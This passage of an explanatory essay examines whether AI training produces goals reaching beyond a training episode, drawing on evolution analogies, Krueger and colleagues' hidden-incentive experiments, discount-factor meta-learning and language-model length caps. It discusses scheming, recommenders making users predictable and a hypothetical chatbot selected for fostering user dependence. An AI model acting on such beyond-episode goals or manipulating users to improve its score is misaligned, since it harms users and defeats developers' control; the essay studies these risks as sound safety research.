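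In a later comment, Pope described the difference as white-box versus black-box optimisation. A white-box method such as gradient descent uses the internal numbers of the system it changes, while a black-box method uses only measurements of the system's performance. He thinks white-box methods give better control even when nobody understands what the numbers mean.

Pope was writing mainly about capabilities, but the argument also applies to goal horizons. Evolution takes only one step per generation, so it could not correct longtermists during the decades of learning that made them longtermists. A model in training has no comparable uncorrected period, because every update depends on how it has just performed. For goal horizons, this difference in correction matters more than the figure of 1.2 billion. An odd goal might form within a thousand uncorrected updates, but might not form over a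 billion updates that each penalised its effects.

Byrnes had reached a similar view with a different argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). He matches the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning during life to the training run, and the adult human to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution, which has no counterpart in the training run. He argues that people will probably keep designing learning algorithms themselves, because automated search has to run each candidate program many times. Search therefore suits programs that are complicated but need little computation, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are fairly simple but may take weeks to run on expensive machines, so it makes more sense for people to design them.

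Byrnes's argument is about who designs the learning algorithm, and doesn't settle what goals the algorithm will produce. But it does suggest that developers are a better match for Singh's outer loop. When they try out reward functions and keep the ones that yield useful models, they are solving the optimal reward problem by hand. Unlike evolution, they can look at a model halfway through training and change the reward.

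### Replies, and the dispute over a book

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human case, and it doesn't apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputed this in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He says it would be strange if this had no effect on what we expected from AI. If that history would have been evidence for one view, the actual history has to be evidence for the other.

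The same reasoning applies to goal horizons. If no human had ever cared about anything after their own death, Wheaton could fairly have cited this as evidence that limited scoring produces limited goals. The existence of people who do care is therefore some evidence against that claim. How strong it is depends on how many of the causes are shared with AI training, which Mowshowitz's argument does not establish.

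Pope's conclusion is also harder to apply here than to capabilities. He attributes the growth of human abilities to a specific mechanism, the transmission of knowledge through culture. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why some people come to care about the year one trillion while their siblings do not. Until somebody does, we cannot say that the cause of this difference is absent from AI training, so Pope's rule for setting the human case aside does not yet apply.

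Mowshowitz also objects to the conditions that Pope sets for repeating the human outcome. He sees no reason why the inner learner would need billions of times more optimisation, as long as it is better at the things that matter. He also does not accept that the outer loop has to leave the inner learner entirely alone. In his view, selection does limit culture, just not well enough. Monastic forms of Christianity were bad for reproduction and stayed small as a result, but they did not disappear. Many monks gave up having children for the sake of an eternal life, which suggests that a correcting process can leave some costly long-horizon goals in place. Gradient descent corrects more often and more directly than evolution, so fewer such goals should survive, though nobody can calculate how many from this comparison.

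A commenter under Pope's essay asked whether more recent training methods, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought while working through a problem, bring back something like two loops. The model may reason at great length before it receives any reward, much as an animal learns for years before selection acts. Another commenter pointed out two differences. Training can adjust the model according to what it wrote in its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot copy an animal's experiences into its offspring. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next. These differences weaken the comparison but do not remove it, because developers may choose to reward only the final answer.

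The argument reached a wider public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises the fourth chapter as arguing that evolution optimised people purely for reproduction, yet people happily use condoms, so developers should not expect training to give AI systems the goals the developers intend. *The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, presents the thinking behind this argument. The pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection are different but denies that the differences affect the lesson. He keeps returning to evolution because it is the only known case of an outer loop producing a general intelligence. That explains why people find the example hard to ignore, but it does not show that evolution closely resembles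 gradient descent.

AI training can also be compared to selective breeding, where a breeder with a purpose replaces blind selection. A farmer who wants a sheepdog that stops when called can keep breeding from dogs that stop. This is closer to what AI developers do, since they choose what to reward. But breeding still has two loops, because the farmer works on genes and each puppy has to learn, so the path from genes to goals remains indirect.

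Other critics attacked the book more broadly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that it offers little evidence for its title. They have a stake in the matter because they work at Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that AI training differs from human evolution in ways that count against pessimism. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responded in part that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in a series of hopeful claims, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 per cent chance. Similarly, showing that unbounded goals can arise does not show how often they do.

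The book's main example, condoms, shows that people's goals differ from fitness. This dispute has largely overlooked that the human goal in this example has the shorter horizon. Sexual pleasure is over within the hour, while selection responds to whether there are grandchildren. A taste for sugar is similar, since the pleasure comes at once and the damage to health comes decades later. Humans therefore have many goals with horizons shorter than the period over which selection acts, and a few with much longer ones. Anyone who uses humans to estimate how often training produces beyond-episode goals has to count both.

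### A single life as the comparison

Pope and Byrnes both prefer to compare training with how one person learns during life. Pope thinks this comparison only has to be more informative than the one with evolution, which he considers a very low standard. The comparison has some clear advantages. A brain, like a neural network, learns by adjusting a huge number of connections, and there are billions of people to observe instead of one species.

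At first sight, the comparison seems to make unbounded goals more likely. Many of the signals that train a brain come within seconds. The Asterisk essay describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised version. This feedback is immediate, though the song may not attract a mate until much later. People get similarly quick feedback from praise, pain and sweetness, and some go on to plant orchards or save for a grandchild's education. If feedback within seconds can produce goals that span decades, Wheaton's idea that such goals need training data spanning decades looks doubtful.

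But a signal that comes quickly can still carry information about the distant future. Singh's box-opening agents learned by a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the agent moves this estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation).

Only r is a reward the agent has already received. The other term is a prediction of later rewards. Each update uses only the next step, but over many updates these predictions let a reward at the end of a long chain affect choices at the start. When training is divided into episodes, the second term is zero at the last step of each episode because no further reward will count. Singh's agents had no episodes, so the term was never set to zero in this way.

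A human life is also continuous, with no resets, so someone who neglects their teeth at twenty can learn from the consequences at fifty. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode for a person's learning lasts from the action until the end of life, or at least until the person can no longer learn. Most goals that span decades fall within that period, so they are not precedents for beyond-episode goals, however far they reach past the last reward signal. On this comparison, the precedents are goals about what happens after one's own death. Such goals are common, but they are weaker evidence than the leap from seconds to decades suggests.

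This objection has a limit, because goals often form before the relevant feedback could have arrived. A ten-year-old who wants to be a surgeon has a goal at least fifteen years away. None of the child's actions has had a consequence that took more than ten years to arrive, so experience of such delays cannot have produced the goal. Perhaps it came from a parent or a television series, much as a language model might acquire a goal from text. The child's wish may be shallow, and most such wishes fade, but some last and lead to careers. A learner can evidently acquire a goal that extends further ahead than its entire training history.

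The continuous stream of experience may still have helped people develop long-term goals. Children repeatedly find that what they did one day still matters the next. A toy they broke on Monday is still broken on Tuesday, and the friend they insulted is still angry. As they grow older they deal with longer and longer delays, and caring about next year, or about a time after their death, continues the same pattern. For a model trained with resets, the toy is whole again at the start of every episode. The model can learn that later steps matter within an episode. It might extend this past the end, since it never observes anything there that would teach it otherwise, but it has less reason to do so than a child. Experiments could measure the difference by giving two models the same tasks and rewards and resetting the environment for only one of them.

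People also go on learning after their goals have formed. Hunger and loneliness still lead even a committed longtermist to seek food and company, and new arguments can change what an adult cares about. Byrnes contrasts this with GPT-3, an early large language model whose parameters stayed fixed while it answered questions, and according to the Asterisk essay no current AI system learns fully continuously. A model has no inborn appetites to distract it from an unbounded goal it acquired in training. It also lacks the later years of learning in which many people first came to care about the distant future. A model that left training with a bounded goal would have to develop that concern by reasoning within a single task, and it would not carry the change over to the next task unless something stored it.

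## When a slower selection process acts on learners

A squirrel that buries acorns in October gets no food from them that day, and its brain may never connect the digging with a meal in January. Natural selection can still favour the habit, because squirrels that enjoy digging for its own sake have more to eat in winter and leave more offspring, who inherit the same taste. An outer loop, such as natural selection, can therefore favour behaviour whose benefits arrive after the horizon of the inner loop, such as the squirrel's own learning. This requires that learners differ in the behaviour, that the benefit reaches a learner before the outer loop scores that learner, and that successors inherit the difference.

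AI training can meet these conditions too, even when developers have set the inner loop to ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration, motivated by recommendation systems, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can improve its score by learning what users like or by making users easier to predict. A learner that ignores future rewards has no incentive to change its users, because doing so improves its score only later. Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding an outer loop would restore that incentive.

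### A game against one's past self

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and adds 1 to its reward at the next step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

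The agent earns 1/2 more now by defecting, whatever it did before. Yet an agent that always defects loses 1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Carlsmith's agent faces the same kind of choice, between taking one unit of reward and leaving ten for the next day's agent.

The agent cannot observe its previous move. Its whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting, which REINFORCE adjusts using only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Agents trained with only this inner loop almost always learned to defect.

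Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it compares the learners' rewards on the last of those steps. It replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, including their policies and learning rates, and then makes small random changes to every learner's learning rate. With this outer loop, the learners often cooperated more than they defected, even though the inner updates still excluded future rewards.

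In the long run, an agent that defects with probability d earns an average of −d/2 per step, so the outer loop, which selects on reward, favours a low d, while each inner-loop update raises d. Selection outweighed the inner updates more often in large populations and with short intervals between selection steps. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. A second test, in which a learner could make one number easier to predict later by mispredicting another now, gave the same result.

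Cooperation appeared even with T = 1, when selection acted after every step, so a longer scoring period cannot explain this result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so is probably collecting the benefit.

They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the first defector earns −1/2 because it now follows its own defection. The copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. Selection replaces the first defector with a copy of the second. According to the payoff table, both defectors then earn −1/2, less than the three remaining cooperators, and selection starts to remove them.

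To isolate the effect of a longer scoring period, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that applied REINFORCE to the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. So an outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps can produce cooperation without copying learners.

These agents are too simple to have goals, since a single probability can't represent the future or concern for it. The experiment shows only that far-sighted behaviour can come from a system whose inner updates are all short-sighted.

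### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning sometimes produced cooperation with no outer loop. When γ = 0, the agent's estimate Q for each action is the average reward it has received after taking that action. The agent took the action with the higher average, except that with probability 0.1 it chose at random. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 ended up mostly cooperative. The pattern persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

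If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while many of its defections follow defection and earn −1/2. The averages therefore compare repeated cooperation with repeated defection rather than the effects of a single move.

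In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. For cooperation, this means that about 7 per cent of cooperative moves followed a defection. For defection, it means that about 57 per cent of defections followed another defection and 43 per cent followed cooperation. The agent must switch from defecting to cooperating about as often as it switches back, so these figures imply that it cooperated about 86 per cent of the time, which matches what the researchers observed.

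The balance can sustain itself. If defecting has the higher average, the agent begins to defect regularly. The first defection earns 1/2, but each later one earns −1/2, so its average falls until cooperating has the higher one again.

However, this happened only from a favourable start, in which the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of having defected and received −1/2, and set the move before its first one to cooperation. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often doing so would fail in practice.

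### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy they call context swapping. It uses as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and every learner moves to the next copy at each step. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the extra reward for whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating lowers the learner's own reward by 1/2 and raises a competitor's by 1, so the outer loop should no longer favour it. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy in time to receive the extra reward from its own cooperation.

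In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners, and it had a similar effect in the prediction test. It also stopped Q-learning from becoming mostly cooperative in any run. Small populations with very frequent selection were an exception. With 10 learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what the service put at the top. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would choose. In the runs with an outer loop, population-based training compared 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps.

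The outer loop made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests also changed more, and the mix of people using the service changed faster. Higher accuracy alone might explain these changes, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training below 60 per cent accuracy and more change above it. The researchers built the simulation so that some change always occurs, so the evidence is the difference between the two kinds of training.

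Adding context swapping made no noticeable difference to how much the audience changed under population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning when there was no outer loop. The researchers think the method does not suit this setting because the copies drift apart. A recommender that has learned to serve one audience moves to another whose tastes have developed differently. In the game, by contrast, the copies differ only in the last move. (Among animals, whether an investment benefits carriers of the investor's genes depends on the structure of the population.)

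### When the outer loop sets the discount factor

An outer loop can also change how steeply the inner learner discounts. Sorg kept γ fixed while he varied the length of an agent's life, so his results do not show whether selection would have made long-lived agents more patient. Other researchers have let an outer process adjust γ.

Some of this work used evolution. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008) named the discount factor as one of the few settings on which reinforcement learning critically depends. They evolved such settings together with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide a learner towards its main ones. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2007), they applied the same combination to robots that had to find energy and reproduce by exchanging "genes" with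 each other.

A later version shows how little such robots need to learn from their reproductive success. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) simulated 1,000 generations of small wheeled robots in a square arena. Each robot learned its basic behaviours from scratch, with a reward of 1 for each energy source it captured and each successful mating. It received no reward for offspring, even though its chance of having them depended on how much energy it had when it mated. Of its 51 genes, 42 controlled shaping rewards, 5 the choice between foraging and mating, and only 4 the learning algorithm's settings.

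*Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007) highlights results for the robots that concern settings other than γ. Random exploration quickly evolved away. Robots that mated more often also tended to have a lower λ, which controls how far back along a chain of actions the credit for a reward spreads. Elfwing attributes this to well-evolved shaping rewards, which give accurate feedback at each step and so reduce the need to pass credit back from a later reward. As with Sorg's fishing agents, selection dealt with a delay by supplying better immediate rewards.

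*Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) reported how γ changed in two versions of Tetris and three Atari games. Twelve learners played each game in parallel, and each adjusted its policy to increase its discounted reward. After every 100 episodes, an outer loop compared their total game scores. It kept the best learner unchanged and filled the other places by selecting among the learners, favouring those with higher scores and occasionally making small random changes to the settings of those it selected.

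All the learners started with γ close to 0.99. The table gives each final average as a number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), which is the combined weight of all future steps if an immediate reward has weight 1.

| Game | Final γ | Equivalent steps | Course during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris with two kinds of piece | 0.9908 | 109 | Stayed near 0.99 |
| Tetris on a small board | 0.9886 | 88 | Fell to about 0.98, then rose |
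| *Alien* | 0.9953 | 213 | Fell, then rose |
| *Amidar* | 0.9880 | 83 | Fairly stable |
| *Assault* | 0.9973 | 370 | Rose throughout |

The outer loop did not push γ steadily towards 1, although its scores covered far more than 370 steps. The Atari agents chose about 15 actions per second and could play for up to five minutes, or 4,500 actions, in each of the 100 episodes. Even the final value for *Assault* corresponds to only about 25 seconds of play. The random changes were small, which probably kept the final values closer to the starting point.

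The same method could recover from a bad start. In the version of Tetris with two kinds of piece, learners with γ fixed at 0.8 and exploration that declined slowly scored an average of 3 points. When the outer loop could adjust the settings from that starting point, the average rose to 270. It adjusted several settings together, so the improvement may not be due to γ alone. This outer loop differs from natural selection because survivors kept everything they had learned. Elfwing and colleagues compare it to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

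*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) helps explain why an outer loop might select a γ well below 1. A sum of rewards over a long future is a noisy measure of whether one action was good, because much of what happens later has nothing to do with that action. Many algorithms therefore learn faster with a lower γ, especially early on. That fits the fall and later rise of γ in two of the games in the table. In the paper's tests on 57 Atari games, a standard agent's median score was 144 per cent of the human level with γ fixed at 0.99, 212 per cent at 0.995, 209 per cent at 0.998 and 115 per cent at 0.999.

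Their own method adjusts γ by gradient descent instead of selection. The agent updates its policy on one sample of experience using the current γ. The method then tests the new policy on another sample, calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed the result, and moves γ in the direction that would have improved it. The test uses a fixed reference value of γ, because otherwise the method could change its own standard of success. With a reference value of 0.995, the method raised the median score from 212 to 268 per cent.

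An outer objective that gives future rewards full weight can produce an inner learner that discounts them. In a small example, Xu and colleagues built a chain of ten states that alternated between a steady reward of 0.1 and a purely random reward. The learner had to predict its future rewards, and the outer objective did not discount them. Yet the method learned a low discount factor γ for the states with random rewards and a high γ for the others, because cutting off the sum of future rewards at the noisy states made the steady rewards easier to learn from.

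Discount factors affect both how much a learner weighs the future and how well it learns. Because of the second effect, an outer loop that scores learners over a long period can still favour those with short horizons. A similar effect may explain part of human impatience, though animals had other reasons to discount, such as the risk of dying before a reward arrives.

Outer objectives can in principle extend past an episode. Xu and colleagues note that their outer objective could use a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps one that spans many episodes. In a follow-up, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues let the outer process learn the inner learner's whole objective, represented by a neural network. Such an outer process could in theory directly make a learner care about later episodes, provided that the outer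 objective depended on those episodes.

### Selection among models and methods

AI developers select among models even when they don't use population-based training. They may train several versions with different settings and keep the best. They save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in training, and choose one to release. Over a longer period, researchers try many training methods and keep those that produce good models.

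In a simplified example from Carlsmith, developers train 1,000 agents to play the video game *StarCraft*, update each of them over 100 games, and keep the one that does best in the final game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, selection would favour doing so, even if the updates within each game did not. But Carlsmith expects outer loops in AI development to be generally weak compared with gradient descent, and thinks it is reasonable to ignore the more diffuse ones when estimating the chance of scheming.

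Rough arithmetic supports him. Picking the best of 1,000 agents conveys at most about 10 bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices, and picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys 4. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters at every step. Selection also can't favour a tendency until it has appeared by other means. If one training run in a hundred produced a model with a particular long-horizon tendency, and that model always won the comparison, keeping the best of ten runs would raise the chance of ending up with the tendency from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. That is a large relative increase, but usually none of the ten runs would produce the tendency.

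Krueger and colleagues' cooperating agents are the obvious counterexample, since selection overcame the inner loop. But their setup favoured selection far more than most AI development does. The policy had one parameter, the outer loop could act every few steps, and each copy inherited its policy intact. By contrast, a developer may choose a checkpoint only a few times in a training run. If the next large model starts from new random parameters, it inherits the developer's methods and perhaps some data, but not the previous model's policy.

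When developers choose between models, the time horizon they select for depends largely on what they measure. If every test resets between tasks, a model gains nothing in a later test by investing in an earlier one. But if a company trains a chatbot on single conversations and chooses between versions by how many users still subscribe after three months, a version that makes users dependent on it could win, even though none of its gradient updates reflected their dependence. If the company then continues training the winner, consequences three months later have affected which model it trains. It would be more accurate to say that this extends the incentivized episode than that it produces a goal beyond it.

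Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, has suggested that self-propagating tendencies would become more common over successive generations of training. He suggests that models might develop a motivation based on an extended idea of reproductive fitness, and might also have some goal in the world that performing well in training would serve. A tendency could spread if developers build a new version from an old one, or train it on text that the old one wrote. As with genes, selection could continue for as long as the copying does.

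Carlsmith includes this kind of propagation among the outer loops he considers weak, so the disagreement is mainly about how strong it is. For now, the number of generations supports his view. Natural selection has had a vast number of generations to amplify small advantages, whereas AI developers have produced only a modest number of major models and deliberately made large changes between them. A tendency that passes through training text also has to leave enough of a trace for the next model to learn it, and to survive any filtering by developers. Shulman's suggestion would be more persuasive if models came to write most of their successors' training data or to choose among candidate successors, because selection could then act more often and with fewer human decisions in between.

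## Death compared with the end of a training episode

Death resembles the end of a training episode in that natural selection scores lives and reinforcement learning scores episodes. But the two endings differ in several ways that could affect a goal horizon, so a person who cares about the world after her own death may not be a close precedent for a model that cares about what follows an episode.

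| | Death | End of a fixed-length episode |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the date? | Accidents, disease, predators and ageing | The developers |
| Can the learner know the date? | Only roughly | Yes, if it can see a clock or count steps |
| Can the learner's actions move it? | Yes | No |
| What happens to the world? | It continues | It returns to a starting state |
| What happens to the learner? | Its learning is lost | It keeps its parameters, which training then updates |

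When a person dies, the world continues without them, but when a training episode ends in a reset, the same learner starts again in a restored world. People therefore get far more evidence about what happens after the endpoint. Nobody observes the aftermath of their own death, but a child whose grandmother dies sees that the grandmother's garden and debts are still there. A simulated robot trained with resets gets no such evidence. Language models fall somewhere in between, because their training data includes many accounts of what happened after someone died or a job ended.

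### The risk of death as a discount

Suppose a person has the same risk h of dying each year and values nothing after death. The second assumption is unrealistic, because of effects on surviving relatives, but it simplifies the calculation. The chance of being alive in t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, so a benefit t years away is worth (1 − h)ᵗ times as much as it would be now. A yearly discount factor of γ = 1 − h has the same effect. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the general result that any policy has the same value for an agent that never dies and discounts by γ at each step as for an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step.

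At h = 0.02, the person can expect to live about another 50 years (1/h). The table compares the weight of future benefits at this risk, at half the risk, and under a fixed limit of 50 years.

| Years until the benefit | h = 0.02 | h = 0.01 | Fixed 50-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0 |

A constant 2 per cent annual risk of death and a fixed 50-year limit give the same expected number of years, but with the annual risk, more than a third of those expected years fall after year 50.

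Halving the risk of death doubles the expected lifespan to 100 years. An animal that breeds at a steady rate would then leave about twice as many offspring, so selection can favour whatever postpones death, such as caution near cliffs. In a training episode with a fixed step limit, no action can extend the episode past that limit to earn more reward. Many simulations end early if a robot falls over, so training does teach robots to stay upright, but it gives them no reason to try to outlast the limit.

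However, the constant-risk formula overstates a person's chance of surviving far into the future. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only under a constant risk does how much longer you are likely to survive not depend on how long you have survived already. Human death rates climb steeply in later life, and almost nobody reaches 110. A thirty-year-old's chance of being alive in 200 years is effectively zero, whereas the formula gives 1.8 per cent. For one person's own survival, death is a limit with an uncertain date, and over centuries it gives no more selfish reason to care about the future than a fixed limit would.

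Uncertainty about the size of the risk lengthens horizons. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, in case the stranger does not come back. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

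Fedus and colleagues take the mathematics from a 1998 paper by Sozou. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, a benefit at delay t has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.02, a benefit 200 years away has a weight of 0.2, about eleven times its weight under a known risk of 0.02. Most of that weight comes from the chance that the risk is well below average.

Episodes of varied length have a similar effect. If half of them last 10 steps and half last 1,000, an agent starting an episode can expect 505 steps on average. If it gets past step 10, it can expect another 990.

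Mortality explains little of how impatient people and animals are. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, researchers promised children a second marshmallow if they left the first one uneaten for 15 minutes, and most could not. At a 2 per cent annual risk of death, the chance of dying in that time is less than one in a million. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* (Villmoare, Klein et al., 2024) also cites evidence that how long animals will wait for a reward is generally unrelated to how long they live.

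Their own explanation is that natural selection has trouble favouring delayed rewards. In their simulation, a population of 500 could settle at a nearby fitness peak or pass over it to reach one further off in time. It reached the distant peak only if that peak was much higher and not too far away, and any uncertainty about the distant peak made reaching it extremely unlikely. The simulation leaves out learning, but it counts against the idea that evolution must have made people far-sighted because death has no fixed date. When the end is uncertain, a goal can have no cut-off and still give the future very little weight.

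### Interrupted runs and real endings

Developers do not always want a robot to behave as if nothing followed the episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes episodes that end in a real terminal state, such as a fall after which the robot can receive no more reward, from episodes that developers interrupt so that the robot can practise from a new starting point.

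Many methods, like Q-learning, add a discounted estimate of later rewards to the latest reward, but leave the estimate out at the last step of an episode. Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving it out only at a real terminal state and keeping it if a time limit ended the episode. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

Suppose a robot earns 1 unit for every step it hops, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it is upright when the run stops, its predicted future reward is up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 units. Diving forward on the last step might gain it 3 units but would forfeit the 100. Training reinforces the dive if the update omits the predicted future reward, and discourages it if the update includes that reward.

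Pardo and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, they treated a limit of 300 steps as a real ending and let the robot see how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end. In another, they trained it on episodes of only 200 steps but added the estimate of future value at the cutoff, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

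That robot kept going because staying balanced over the next hundred steps left it well placed to do the same again. Its goal horizon was far shorter than a million steps, since at γ = 0.99 a reward even 1,000 steps ahead has almost no weight. The experiment is better evidence that short episodes can produce behaviour that continues long after they end than that they can produce concern for the distant future.

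The learner bases its estimate at the cut-off on other runs in which it reached similar situations earlier and saw what followed, because the reset prevents it from seeing what would follow in this one. As Pardo and colleagues point out, this works only if the robot starts from sufficiently varied positions. The estimate is a forecast built into the update, and like an evaluator's forecast, it can favour actions because of predicted consequences that never themselves affect training.

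It also matters whether the agent knows when the episode will end. Another test by Pardo and colleagues has a safe state and a trap. Jumping into the trap gives a reward of 1, and every later step there gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts ten steps, an agent that knows which step it is on should wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth. An agent that cannot tell the steps apart does best by never jumping, which is also the best policy without a time limit.

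The time limit looks like a random chance of termination to an agent without a clock, much as death does to an animal. Nothing after the limit affects training, as before. But the agent cannot behave differently as the limit approaches, so what it has learned carries over more easily to a run that continues past it.

### Where language-model runs end

Developers who train language models usually cap the length of an answer, and some answers reach the cap unfinished. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a cap of about 8,000 tokens cut off about 40 per cent of one model's answers at the start of training. An unfinished answer typically scores zero even if it would have been correct, so the cap acts as a real ending. Models adapt to the cap. In the experiments of *PAEC* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of answers at first but far fewer later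 in training.

Some developers instead leave unfinished answers out of the update. *DAPO* (2025) reports that this made training more stable than penalising them, because a penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which so many good answers hit the length cap that excluding them left too little data to train on, and the remedy was to raise the cap.

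*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a method from ByteDance, is closer to partial-episode bootstrapping. It pauses each answer after 8,000 tokens, updates the model using an estimate of the answer's final score, and lets the answer continue in the next round of training, up to 24,000 tokens. Because the estimate covers only that answer's score, it does not reward the model for what a user later does with the answer.

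Agents that work on long tasks can also run out of context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to continue past this point. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its work and carries on from that summary and its most recent steps. The final reward reinforces the summaries along with the rest of the work. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote the summaries, accuracy on a programming benchmark varied from 49 to 55.5 per cent.

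Li and colleagues allow at most three summaries per run, so a run can be up to four times as long as the context window. They also set γ to 1, so a reward keeps its full value however late in the run it comes. This combination of a fixed cap and no discounting resembles the fixed 50-year limit more than a constant risk of death. The method is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

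Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mosaic* that most agent training still assumes one continuous session. Their method trains a model on tasks that continue across several sessions, some of which it may delegate to helper agents. Successful runs get more credit if they used fewer sessions, and failed runs get less blame if they used more. On a test of difficult web research, accuracy was 38.9 per cent, compared with 35.3 per cent when every session received the same credit, and the average number of sessions fell from 3.17 to 2.35. A model trained this way can prolong a run, but it has a reason to do so only while the task remains unsolved.

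Some methods reward a model's work in one session for its effect on later sessions. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a model stores information in some sessions and answers questions in others, and training scores the storage sessions by the average quality of the answers in the same run. *MEMENTO* (2026) similarly uses the final outcome to reinforce notes from earlier context windows. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) groups several attempts at a game such as Minesweeper, so that a model can use the early attempts to gather information for the later ones. The incentivized episode is then the whole group, even though each attempt is called an episode.

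Agents may have more continuity in deployment than in training. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a memory tool that preserves information across sessions of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs everything that happened and stores the log outside the context window, so an agent can resume after a crash. The world continues between sessions, as it does after a death, and some of what the agent knew is also preserved. A memory file does not change the goals that training put in the parameters. But if a model learned to care only about "this session", the file makes it less clear where that concern should stop.

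### Steps and tokens compared with years

Even a model that learns a time limit may not learn it in hours or days. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which uses whatever units suit the model's computations, such as steps in a simulation, tokens, or forward passes (single runs of the network). The amount of model time in an hour changes when developers pause training or run a simulation at a different speed. It also varies in ordinary conversation. As *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) illustrates, a user who thinks while typing may produce a few tokens over a long period, while one who pastes in a document produces a great many almost at once.

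Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks and keystrokes, because training sets that limit. It is unclear what the limit becomes when the assistant later understands calendars or starts to act in the real world. Those 100 actions might take a minute or, if the assistant has to wait for replies, a month.

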